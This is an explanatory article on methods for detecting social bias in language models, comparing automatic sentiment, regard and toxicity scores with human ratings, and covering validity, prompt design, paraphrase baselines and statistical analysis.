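# Identifying social bias in language models with automatic scores and human judgement

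## Social bias, automatic scores and human readers

A language model shows social bias when it systematically portrays or treats some social groups less fairly than others. Researchers look for it by computing scores from the model's text and by asking people to judge the text, and the two methods can give different results. Given the opening words "The Black man worked as", OpenAI's language model GPT-2 continued with "a pimp for 15 years". In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) replaced "The Black man" with the placeholder XYZ and ran the sentence through two popular sentiment analyzers, programs that rate how positive or negative a text is. Both rated it neutral, understandably, since it contains no insult and is phrased like a line in a CV. Most readers would still find it demeaning, especially compared with GPT-2's continuation for the White man, who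 worked as a police officer, a judge and president of the United States.

A sentiment score is an automatic indicator, a number that a program computes and that researchers take as a sign of bias. Other indicators use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent words or texts so that those with similar uses lie close together. If the vectors for one group's names lie nearer to unpleasant words than the vectors for another group's names do, a researcher may count the difference as bias. Indicators cost little to run and give the same text the same score every time. Readers cost more, get tired and disagree with one another, but they can see what is wrong with the sentence about the pimp. A study that uses both tests how far the indicator can replace the reader's judgement.

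The field began with tests on word vectors. The best known is based on the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words into categories, as Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*. Sentiment scores for whole sentences came next, followed by objections to both methods. In *Unmasking Nationality Bias*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) called for human evaluation, arguing that automatic indicators leave out the people who read the text and can themselves be biased.

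### What the word "bias" covers

Whether a score shows bias depends partly on whether the definition of bias requires unfairness. Venkit and colleagues follow Friedman and Nissenbaum, who call discrimination bias only if it is both systematic and unfair. Morehouse and colleagues use a broader definition from psychology, which counts any departure from neutrality in either direction. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) scored generated texts on a scale from −1 to 1 and found that gpt-4o-mini's texts about women scored 0.14, against 0.11 for its texts about men. That gap may already be a small bias under the psychological definition, but under Friedman and Nissenbaum's, someone still has to identify who is worse off because of it, which the score doesn't show.

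Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% gave a vague reason for studying it or none at all. Papers used "racial bias" for word vectors that put African American names closer to unpleasant words, for sentiment programs that score a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and for toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The detectors harm the people who write the tweets, while the word vectors concern how a system depicts people who may never use it. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For the toxicity detectors, researchers might say that the scores repeat an old prejudice that the dialect is bad English, get its speakers' posts removed, and push speakers to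 write differently.

The survey distinguishes two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from portraying a group as inferior, reducing it to a stereotype or leaving it out. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. The sentence about the pimp does representational harm even if no employer ever sees it. Papers often justify work on stereotypes by pointing to unfair hiring that could result, but they seldom check for it. In the survey, 21% of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

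Results that seem to conflict sometimes concern different harms. Morehouse and colleagues compare two findings about gender and occupation. In one, language models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse. In the other, a model gave equal scores to equally good résumés from men and women. Both can be true, since a model may show a stereotype in one task and not in another. Neither result is enough to conclude that the model is or is not biased in general.

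### From a construct to a score

Disrespect towards a group is a construct, meaning the thing a researcher wants to measure, as opposed to the score that stands for it. It can't be measured directly from a text. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this distinction from the social sciences into computing and argued that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between construct and score. In its clearest case, American hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but the software they used predicted future costs. Costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients picked for the extra-care programme were Black. A researcher who uses sentiment to measure disrespect makes the same kind of substitution.

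Jacobs and Wallach also use height to show how a score can go wrong. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles doesn't remove this error, which distorts the comparison between men and women.

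The same arithmetic applies to a sentiment gap, the difference in sentiment scores between texts about two groups:

measured gap = (true value for A − true value for B) + (average error for A − average error for B)

In an invented example, texts about groups A and B are equally respectful and all deserve a score of 0.10. The program scores the texts about A correctly but subtracts 0.08 whenever B's name appears, so it reports a gap of 0.08 that is entirely error. Scoring ten times as many texts reduces the random error but not this gap, which makes the false result look more certain. An error that was the same for both groups would cancel out. Conversely, a program that rates both "pimp" and "police officer" as neutral reports no gap where readers see a wide one.

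Validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom an official formula scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which casts doubt on the formula whatever it is meant to measure. But a reliable score can still be invalid. A sentiment program will rate the sentence about the pimp as neutral every time, and so consistently miss the bias in it.

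*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a construct to a score with fewer mistakes. It separates four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instruments and the resulting measurements. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. The broad idea covers every group and every sense of "demean". To define it, a researcher picks certain groups, lists the patterns that count, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and decides that the extent of demeaning text is the number of times these patterns occur. The researcher builds an instrument only after settling this definition. The instrument may be a program or a set of people with written guidelines, and the researcher applies it to a sample of texts.

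An explicit list of patterns lets outsiders object before anyone computes a score. In an industry evaluation that Wallach and colleagues worked on, the list had left out calling disabled people "inspirational", which a sentiment program would count as praise. By contrast, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, were built almost directly from a loose definition, so the crowdworkers who wrote and checked their items had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalization is a stereotype.

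There is no agreed list of correct answers for such a construct, so researchers have to collect several kinds of evidence for validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds, and Wallach and colleagues apply them to demeaning text.

| Kind of validity | Question about a score for demeaning text |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to someone who reads the texts? |
| Content | Does the score cover the main parts of the construct, and nothing else? |
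| Convergent | Does it agree with measures of the same construct that have already stood up to testing? |
| Discriminant | Does it come apart from measures of other things, such as negative sentiment? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the score, such as whether the prompt named one of the groups? |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know, for instance that demeaning text draws complaints from users? |
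| Consequential | What follows from using it, for instance if a filter removes disabled people's accounts of their own lives? |

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models for their jobs. All 12 had rejected publicly available instruments because they doubted that the instruments were valid or suited the system they were evaluating. One found that many samples in a dataset meant for gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained gendered words. The same person said that when a score comes without a comparison, "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Twelve interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, and Harvey and colleagues do not claim that they do.

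### Why a human rating is also a measurement

Checking an automatic score against readers' ratings has limits because the ratings can also be wrong. The readers themselves, the question they are asked, the guidelines and the way the researcher combines their answers can each introduce error. The instructions alone can change the ratings. In an experiment that Blodgett and colleagues describe, annotators who had learned that a tweet might be in another dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive.

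Readers' backgrounds also affect their ratings. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, asked 57 people to rate answers that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Ratings varied with the rater's native language, experience of working with AI and familiarity with rating tasks, though the finding on familiarity rests on only six people who had done such work before. Raters also marked answers down for small grammar mistakes. Some raters also seemed inattentive. For *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), 75 online workers rated bias in model answers, but 26 failed a quality check and two more gave nearly constant scores, which left 47. Because the full answers were often a page long, the 47 rated summaries written by a language model, so their ratings depend partly on what the summaries kept.

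Careful readers from the affected group can still disagree. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had a language model write short stories about disabled people and asked disabled readers about them. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants labelled the sentence ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, and objected to the excessive praise and the low expectations behind it. An average rating would be a mild score that reflects neither group's view.

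If a study aims to measure disrespect as members of a group experience it, those members' ratings are a much closer measure than a count of positive and negative words. But when an automatic score and a human rating disagree, a researcher can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong, or whether they measure different things. Asking the readers why they answered as they did can help.

### Three ways to combine numbers and interviews

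A mixed-method design collects numerical and qualitative evidence and uses each to interpret the other. Schoonenboom and Johnson (2017), in *How to Construct a Mixed Methods Research Design*, require at least one "point of integration", where researchers connect the two kinds of evidence. A table of scores followed by unrelated quotations would not qualify. Lorenzini, Osorio-Galeano and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research*, describe three basic designs.

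An explanatory sequential design starts with numbers and uses interviews to explain them. Venkit and colleagues had readers rate articles about different countries and then interviewed the same readers about their ratings.

An exploratory sequential design starts with qualitative work and uses it to build the quantitative part. For example, the WinoQueer benchmark (2023) tests English-language models for biases that LGBTQ+ people had themselves reported, and *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) adapts it to Dutch. Starting with qualitative work is useful for harms that outsiders might not think to look for.

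A convergent design collects both kinds of evidence in the same period and compares them. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked disabled people to rate social media comments, and some of the participants also explained their ratings in the same survey. The disabled readers rated the ableist comments 7.07 out of 10 for toxicity on average, while commercial toxicity classifiers averaged 2.46. The written explanations help show what the classifiers missed.

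### The order of steps

Researchers first specify the harm they are studying and the groups it concerns, because these determine which prompts to write and what would be a fair comparison. They then generate texts and compute automatic scores from the texts' wording or vectors. Next, they collect ratings from readers, who should not see the scores, and compare the two to learn how large the scores' error is and whether it differs between groups. If it does, they correct the estimate of bias. They can also test whether a model judge, a language model that rates texts in place of people, agrees with the readers well enough to do some of the rating. Interviews follow the ratings in an explanatory design, so that the researchers can ask about texts on which scores and readers disagreed, and come first in an exploratory design, where they help decide what to measure. Finally, the researchers combine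 the scores, ratings and interviews into one finding that includes any remaining conflicts between them.

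## Choosing the groups, the prompts and a baseline

Blodgett and colleagues advise researchers to state the harm. Two or three sentences, written before the first prompt, are enough to turn a suspicion such as "this model is ageist" into a guide for choosing which texts to generate. A researcher who suspects that a story-writing assistant makes older characters helpless might write: "The assistant shows older characters needing help with ordinary tasks more often than younger characters in the same situation. This demeans older people by presenting incompetence as part of age." The researcher now knows which groups to compare, what kind of text to request, what to look for in it and what to hold constant. The statement also excludes differences between the groups that are not the harm in question, such as older characters being retired more often.

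The way a prompt names a group can affect the measured bias. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, had models label the sentiment of sentences that differed only in the race they named, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". Most models misread neutral or positive sentences about White people as negative more often than the average across groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is prejudice. They hypothesize that the models may be reacting to unusual wording, because English texts tend to mention race only when a person isn't White, which makes "White president" a less familiar phrase than "Black president". An easy precaution is to add a version of each sentence that names no race, which shows how much each label changes the result.

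### Templates and open-ended requests

A template is a fixed sentence with a slot for the group, like the "worked as" prompts of Sheng and colleagues. Templates make texts easy to compare, but they limit which biases a test can find, and few users write prompts like them. *BOLD* (2021) instead takes 23,679 prompts from the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, covering 43 subgroups.

The two kinds of prompt can give different results. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) divided the average toxicity of GPT-2's texts about women by that of its texts about men. When the model added ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the ratio was 1.27 with a set of simple templates and 1.07 with the Wikipedia prompts. When it added fifty, the Wikipedia prompts gave the higher ratio, 1.43 compared with 1.23 for the templates.

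Models can also answer differently when a prompt resembles a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six open models preferred for a person with, say, long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction. When it did both, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published benchmarks, the bias scores changed and sometimes reversed direction. The models may have learned that text about gender bias uses more neutral pronouns, so Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that models know they are being tested. Whatever the cause, a low bias score on such a prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

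An open-ended request, such as one for a short story, avoids much of this and can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked three models for stories of up to ten sentences set in 87 locations, such as schools and hospitals. Each setup with two characters produced over 29,000 stories. Another language model listed each character's main traits and split compound descriptions into single traits, and a program merged traits with similar meanings. Pan and colleagues then kept the traits whose frequency differed significantly between groups and dropped those true by definition, such as "female" for women. The remaining associations included expected ones, such as women with anxiety in healthcare settings, and less expected ones, such as Black characters with entrepreneurship.

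The stories were mostly cheerful by default. When the prompt asked for difficulties and conflict, the number of distinctive traits in one model's stories rose from 277 to 524 for women and from 167 to 329 for men. For race, the counts barely changed but the content did, and traits such as "struggles to communicate" appeared more often for Asian characters.

These lists are best used as leads to investigate. Pan and colleagues score a trait by how much more often it occurs with one group than with the group where it is rarest. If a trait appears in 30% of stories about three groups and 5% of stories about the fourth, it counts as distinctive of all three. Their significance threshold of 0.05 would also flag about 50 of every 1,000 traits that had no link to any group. An association with entrepreneurship isn't obviously a harm, so readers still have to judge whether it is one.

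### Counterfactual prompts and the baseline

Counterfactual prompts are identical except for the group they name. A change in the model's output may not be due to the group, because models also react to changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded a sentence without changing the gender, the model changed 14.1% of its answers.

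Yang and colleagues therefore propose a paraphrase baseline, which tests whether swapping the group has a larger effect than rewording the prompt. The rewording should change about the same share of tokens as the swap, because answers changed more often when paraphrases altered more of the text. They applied the test to an earlier study that had reported that models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for emphatic language and none for gender. Running the same prompt repeatedly was not a sufficient check. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

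Some effects remain after comparison with the baseline. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in biographies of professors and nurses to female, models shifted measurably towards "nurse", though seldom far enough to change the final answer. Counting changed answers can't show the direction of this shift. A result below the baseline also doesn't prove that a model is fair, because paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too high, and the medical datasets in the reanalysis were small.

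Some differences between counterfactual texts are also appropriate. For example, advice on pregnancy should depend on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) separately measures cases where the group is relevant to the answer, so that a model doesn't score well by ignoring relevant facts.

A comparison between two groups shows whether the model treats them differently. It can't show whether the model is worse than the people whose writing it learned from. For that, a researcher needs human-written text about the same groups, such as the news articles that Venkit and colleagues used. Suppose that sentiment scores come out like this:

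| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Generated text | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The model favours group A by 0.10, half the gap found in human writing. A critic can fairly object to the remaining gap, as can a developer who replies that the model didn't add to it. The written statement of harm should therefore specify whether the concern is any gap between the groups or only bias that the model adds. Human-written text may itself be prejudiced, so it is not a neutral standard. The comparison also fails if the genres differ, because news reports about a country will be gloomier than stories set there, whether a person or a model writes them.

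### One group at a time, or a forced choice

A prompt can present one group or make the model choose between two. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts existing benchmarks so that each can be run both ways. In its toy example, a school needs a maths teacher. The single version asks whether the school should hire Mary, yes or no, and a separate prompt would ask the same about James. The comparative version asks which of the two the school should hire, with nothing in the prompt to favour either.

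The main analysis covered ten open-weight models and five benchmarks, with 25 answers per prompt and the options presented in both orders. It measured a parity gap, which is the share of answers favouring one target minus the share favouring the other. The gap runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means equal treatment. On RedditBias, which pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones, the gender gap was between 0.51 and 0.82 in the forced choice, which was 0.46 to 0.73 larger than when the same models judged the sentences one at a time. The direction of the gap varied by benchmark. Models favoured women when handing out advantages and attributed toxic remarks mostly to men.

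The difference between single and comparative versions was no longer significant when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. The large gaps also depended on an instruction to reason step by step. Without it, the forced-choice gap of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on RedditBias fell from 0.77 to 0.00.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that forced choices reveal prejudice that single questions miss, but forced choices may also magnify it. A model that finds Mary and James almost equally suitable can answer "yes" to both, for a gap of 0, but if it must pick one and picks James every time, the gap is 1. Letting models decline to choose helped in some cases. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about ambiguous situations, models declined in 80% to nearly 100% of answers, and the overall gap shrank in nine out of ten models. It makes sense to choose the format that matches the product.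 A tool that ranks job applicants compares people, so a forced choice is a fair test of it. The story assistant usually describes one character at a time, so single questions suit it better.

### When one template produces the whole gap

Researchers often average over templates as if they were interchangeable. In this invented example, each figure is the mean sentiment of 100 texts:

| Template | Group A | Group B | Gap |
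|---|---|---|---|
| X worked as | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| X was known for | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| X's neighbours said | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| X spent the weekend | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| X was stopped by | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| **Mean** | **0.17** | **0.09** | **0.08** |

The researcher wants to know about prompts in general but has tried only five, so the relevant data are the five gaps, one per prompt. Their mean is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.30 and doesn't support a general gap. A test that treats all the texts as independent would understate this uncertainty. If the 500 scores in each group have a standard deviation of about 0.35, that test gives a standard error of 0.022, and the gap looks conclusive at 3.6 times its standard error. The data do suggest something specific about being stopped, perhaps by the police, which the researcher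 could follow up with more prompts on that subject.

A random effect builds this caution into a statistical model. It treats the templates as a sample from the many that someone could have written, estimates how much results vary between them, and allows for that variation in the uncertainty of the overall result. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used random effects for both templates and trait words:

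association score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

The score measures how strongly a model links a gendered word with a trait such as "cautious". Gender is a fixed effect, the difference the researchers want to estimate. Statisticians call an equation with both fixed and random effects a mixed model. This is different from a mixed-method design, because it uses only numbers.

Shrestha and colleagues tested mostly older models that fill in blanks, using six templates. Two were plain, such as "my mother is cautious", and four included the word "personality". For empathy traits in BERT-large, the bias score in favour of men was 2.49 with the plain templates, 0.07 with the "personality" templates and 0.99 with all six, so the combined score describes neither kind of template well.

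The equation is weak here because its term (1 | template) lets each template have its own general level but assumes the same gender gap in all of them. Applied to the invented table, the equation would still put the gap at about four standard errors. Letting the gap vary too requires the term (1 + gender | template), which needs more than a handful of templates to estimate reliably.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

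The same reasoning shows how to spend a fixed budget of texts. With *J* templates and *n* texts per template for each group,

variance of the mean gap = τ²/*J* + 2σ²/(*Jn*)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gap between templates and σ that of scores within a template. More texts per template shrink only the last term. If τ is 0.10 and σ is 0.30, five templates with 200 texts each give a standard error of 0.047. Fifty templates with 20 texts each cost the same and give 0.019.

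Researchers should also decide beforehand whether to measure typical texts or the worst ones. Akyürek and colleagues generated 20 continuations per prompt and compared toxicity in texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans with toxicity in texts about European Americans. The ratio was 1.32 when counting only the most toxic continuations, but 1.05 over the ten most toxic. Refusals can also distort the sample, because if they are more common for one group, the remaining texts are no longer a fair comparison. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which had models rate places on subjective qualities, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61% in one setting.

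Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At 0, it always picks the most likely word. Suppose a model continues a sentence about a man with "doctor" 52% of the time and "nurse" 48%, and reverses those figures for a woman. The share of doctors differs by 4 percentage points at temperature 1, but at 0 every man is a doctor and every woman is a nurse. A slur with a probability of 1%, however, can appear at temperature 1 but never at 0. Raising the temperature can therefore increase or reduce measured bias, and studies have found both. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.51 to 0.43 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali culture, agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 over the same range.

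Other settings can also change a model's bias score. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion language models, which fill in a masked passage over several steps. Across 24 settings, each model's bias score changed by more than 40%, and the ranking of the models often changed too. It makes sense to start with the settings users get, then try a few others to see whether the conclusion holds.

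### Hiding the group's name from raters

Before raters score the texts, the researcher can replace the group's name with a placeholder such as XYZ. If the researcher also removes pronouns, place names and other clues, a rater who dislikes the group can't mark down the texts about it.

Hiding the group's name also hides many stereotypes. Without the word "blind", the sentence about the woman and her coffee in Smith and colleagues' study is just a little overwritten, and nobody could object to it as ableist. Hiding names suits questions about openly insulting language, but it works badly for condescension or clichés, where the harm comes from pairing the description with the group.

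No published study seems to have measured how much hiding names changes ratings of generated text. Researchers can measure this in their own study by randomly assigning raters to read the texts with or without names. If the ratings differ, the cause could be the raters' own prejudice or a stereotype that is only visible when the names are shown, so researchers need to ask raters for their reasons to tell which.

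## Scoring sentiment, regard and toxicity

Once a model has generated the texts, researchers use a program to give each text a numerical score, then compare the scores between groups. Most studies use one of three scores. Sentiment is the overall tone of a text. Regard is how positively or negatively the text makes a particular group appear, whatever its tone. Toxicity is how rude or abusive the language is. Some programs compute a score by adding up the values of words on a list, while others use a classifier trained on texts labelled by people.

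### Adding up the words on a list

VADER, a sentiment scorer that many bias studies use, is a word list with a few rules. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons and had ten online workers rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They kept the roughly 7,500 with a non-zero average and a standard deviation below 2.5, a lenient limit on a nine-point scale. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Hutto and Gilbert told the workers to pick the value that "most other people" would choose. This reduced disagreement, but it also means the list contains guesses about the majority's view, which may differ from the view of the people a word describes.

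The rules adjust the values to the context. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact numbers. "Not" multiplies the value of the word after it by −0.74, "very" moves it about 0.29 further from zero, and "but" halves all values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. VADER then adds up the values and converts the total, *S*, to a score between −1 and 1:

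score = *S* / √(*S*² + 15)

In the sentence "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", "great" contributes 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55 and "horrible" contributes −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75. The total is −2.20, which gives a score of −0.49. Hutto and Gilbert treat scores above 0.05 as positive, scores below −0.05 as negative and anything in between as neutral.

VADER does well at the task it was designed for. On about 4,200 tweets, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average rating of 20 people, about as closely as one person's ratings did. But words that aren't on its word list add nothing to the total, so a sentence without any listed words scores 0, even if it describes a demeaning life.

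### Learning from labelled texts

A trained classifier has no list to inspect. Developers usually start with a language model such as Google's BERT, which turns each token into a vector and adjusts the vector to the words around it. They then train the model further on texts that people have labelled positive or negative. For a new text, the classifier computes one number for each label, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. With the numbers *a* for positive and *b* for negative,

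P(positive) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, the probability is 0.88, and if they are 3 and −3, it is 0.998. This probability measures the classifier's confidence in the label, not the strength of the feeling, so a mildly pleasant sentence can score as high as an ecstatic one if both are clearly positive.

A classifier with only positive and negative labels also cannot label a sentence neutral. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) generated sentences about people of various genders, religions and disabilities, and tried five sentiment metrics on them. A two-label classifier rated some neutral sentences as highly negative. Another tool made finer distinctions but seemed less accurate when people reviewed its scores. Magee and colleagues reported the two-label results because other researchers commonly use that classifier,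 and checked them against a less extreme conversion of the same scores. Using a common classifier makes results easier to compare across studies, but those studies may then share its errors.

The training texts also affect how reliable a sentiment score is. Many sentiment classifiers were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Accuracy above 90% on that collection shows that a classifier can usually tell whether a critic liked a film, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier can score a short story with a disabled character correctly.

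### From scores to a gap

Suppose that a scorer running from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) rates four texts about each of two groups:

| | Scores | Mean | Share below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Group B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

The difference in mean scores is 0, although half the texts about group B are hostile and the other half are gushing. Comparing the share of negative texts can reveal the problem, but the result depends on the cut-off. If "negative" means a score below 0.05, neither group has any negative texts. If it means a score below 0.6, all of group A's texts are negative and only half of group B's are, so A seems worse off.

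The Wasserstein-1 distance needs no cut-off. When the groups have the same number of texts, the researcher sorts each group's scores, pairs them in order from lowest to highest, and averages the absolute differences. In the example, every pair differs by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. For scores between 0 and 1, the distance also equals the gap between the groups' shares of texts above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. In the example, that gap is 0.5 for cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

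The distance has no direction, so it would still be 0.4 if the groups swapped scores. It is also never negative, so chance differences don't cancel out. If the scores of two identical groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected distance is about 0.06 with 50 texts per group and 0.014 with 1,000. A researcher can see how much of a distance could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the distance each time.

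Some studies divide one group's mean by the other's instead. Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-2's texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as its texts about Hinduism when the model added ten tokens, but 3.8 times as toxic when it added forty. Ratios can change this much when the denominator is close to zero. An increase from 0.001 to 0.018 is also eighteenfold, though both scores are very low. Ratios make even less sense for VADER scores, whose averages can be zero or negative.

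### Sentiment gaps across many templates

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to use the Wasserstein-1 distance to measure sentiment bias. In its opening example, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant. The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores was 0.13.

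For the main study, they trained two models of about GPT-2's size, one on news and one on Wikipedia. They wrote ten templates each for countries, occupations and personal names, and sampled 1,000 sentences per completed prompt. They summarized the results in two scores, both of which are 0 for a perfectly even-handed model. With *M* templates and *K* groups,

individual fairness = 2 / (*M* *K* (*K* − 1)) × Σ W₁(scores for group *a* in template *m*, scores for group *b* in template *m*)

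group fairness = (1 / *K*) × Σ W₁(all scores for group *a*, scores for all groups together)

The first sum runs over all templates and all pairs of groups, so individual fairness is the average distance between two versions of the same prompt. Group fairness pools the templates before comparing groups, which can hide differences. If one template gives group A scores of 0.9 and group B scores of 0.1, and another does the reverse, individual fairness is 0.8. But each group's pooled scores are half 0.9 and half 0.1, so group fairness is 0.

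Huang and colleagues also compared their automatic sentiment scores with human ratings of sentiment. Nineteen annotators rated 100 generated sentences, with two annotators per sentence. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for a BERT classifier, 0.75 for a commercial Google service and 0.67 for a simple count of positive and negative words. These respectable correlations support using the programs to measure sentiment, but they don't show whether sentiment is a good measure of unfairness.

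The study's other human check tested bias more directly. Huang and colleagues had trained a version of the model with a penalty for treating groups differently, and they recomputed individual fairness from human sentiment ratings of 50 sentences per prompt. The distance between designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, close to what chance would produce in the simple case above. The distance between Libya and Iceland fell from 0.291 to 0.155. So readers also found the tone more even, at least for these two pairs. However, a model can lower its bias score partly by writing about something else. At the strongest setting of this penalty, the share of the news model's continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 2.4%.

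### Regard, or how the group comes across

A text's tone and the impression it gives of a group can point in opposite directions. Sheng and colleagues introduced regard to separate the two, and illustrated the difference with these sentences:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | positive | negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | negative | positive |
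| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful. | positive | positive |
| XYZ was a major bully. | negative | negative |

To find out how often this matters, they collected 360 generated sentences, half from prompts about what a person was known for or described as, and half from prompts about jobs. Three annotators labelled each sentence for both sentiment and regard, with XYZ in place of the group's name. Sheng and colleagues kept the 302 sentences that a majority had labelled positive, neutral or negative. On these three labels, agreement corrected for chance was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, where 1 is perfect. Regard was thus no harder to agree on than sentiment. The Spearman correlations were as follows:

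| | Descriptions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sentiment and regard are almost the same in descriptions of people, probably because these are full of adjectives that praise or criticize. Sentences about jobs mostly use neutral words whose meaning depends on what people think of the job. For these sentences, even the annotators' sentiment labels matched regard only moderately well, so a perfect sentiment scorer would still miss part of what readers see.

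VADER's correlations may also be too high, because Sheng and colleagues used VADER to pick the sentences. For each prompt, they took three that VADER scored as positive and three that it scored as negative. This made the sample varied but left out sentences that VADER scored as neutral, including any demeaning ones.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that readers see positive regard in 70% of the texts that VADER rates positive, neutral regard in 20% and negative regard in 10%, and that these percentages are reversed for texts that VADER rates negative. A sample of half positive and half negative texts gives a correlation of 0.67. Now suppose that VADER rates 60% of ordinary output neutral, and that readers divide these texts evenly between the three labels. The correlation across all texts is only 0.45, although VADER and the readers still rate texts in the same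 way.

Sheng and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier to score regard automatically. It was right about 80% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences. If a classifier gets 24 out of 30 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. On new texts from GPT-2, the classifier found larger differences than VADER in how often groups received negative scores. Sheng and colleagues took this as a sign that sentiment scores may understate bias. That is plausible given the human labels, but 30 test sentences are too few to show whether the classifier makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

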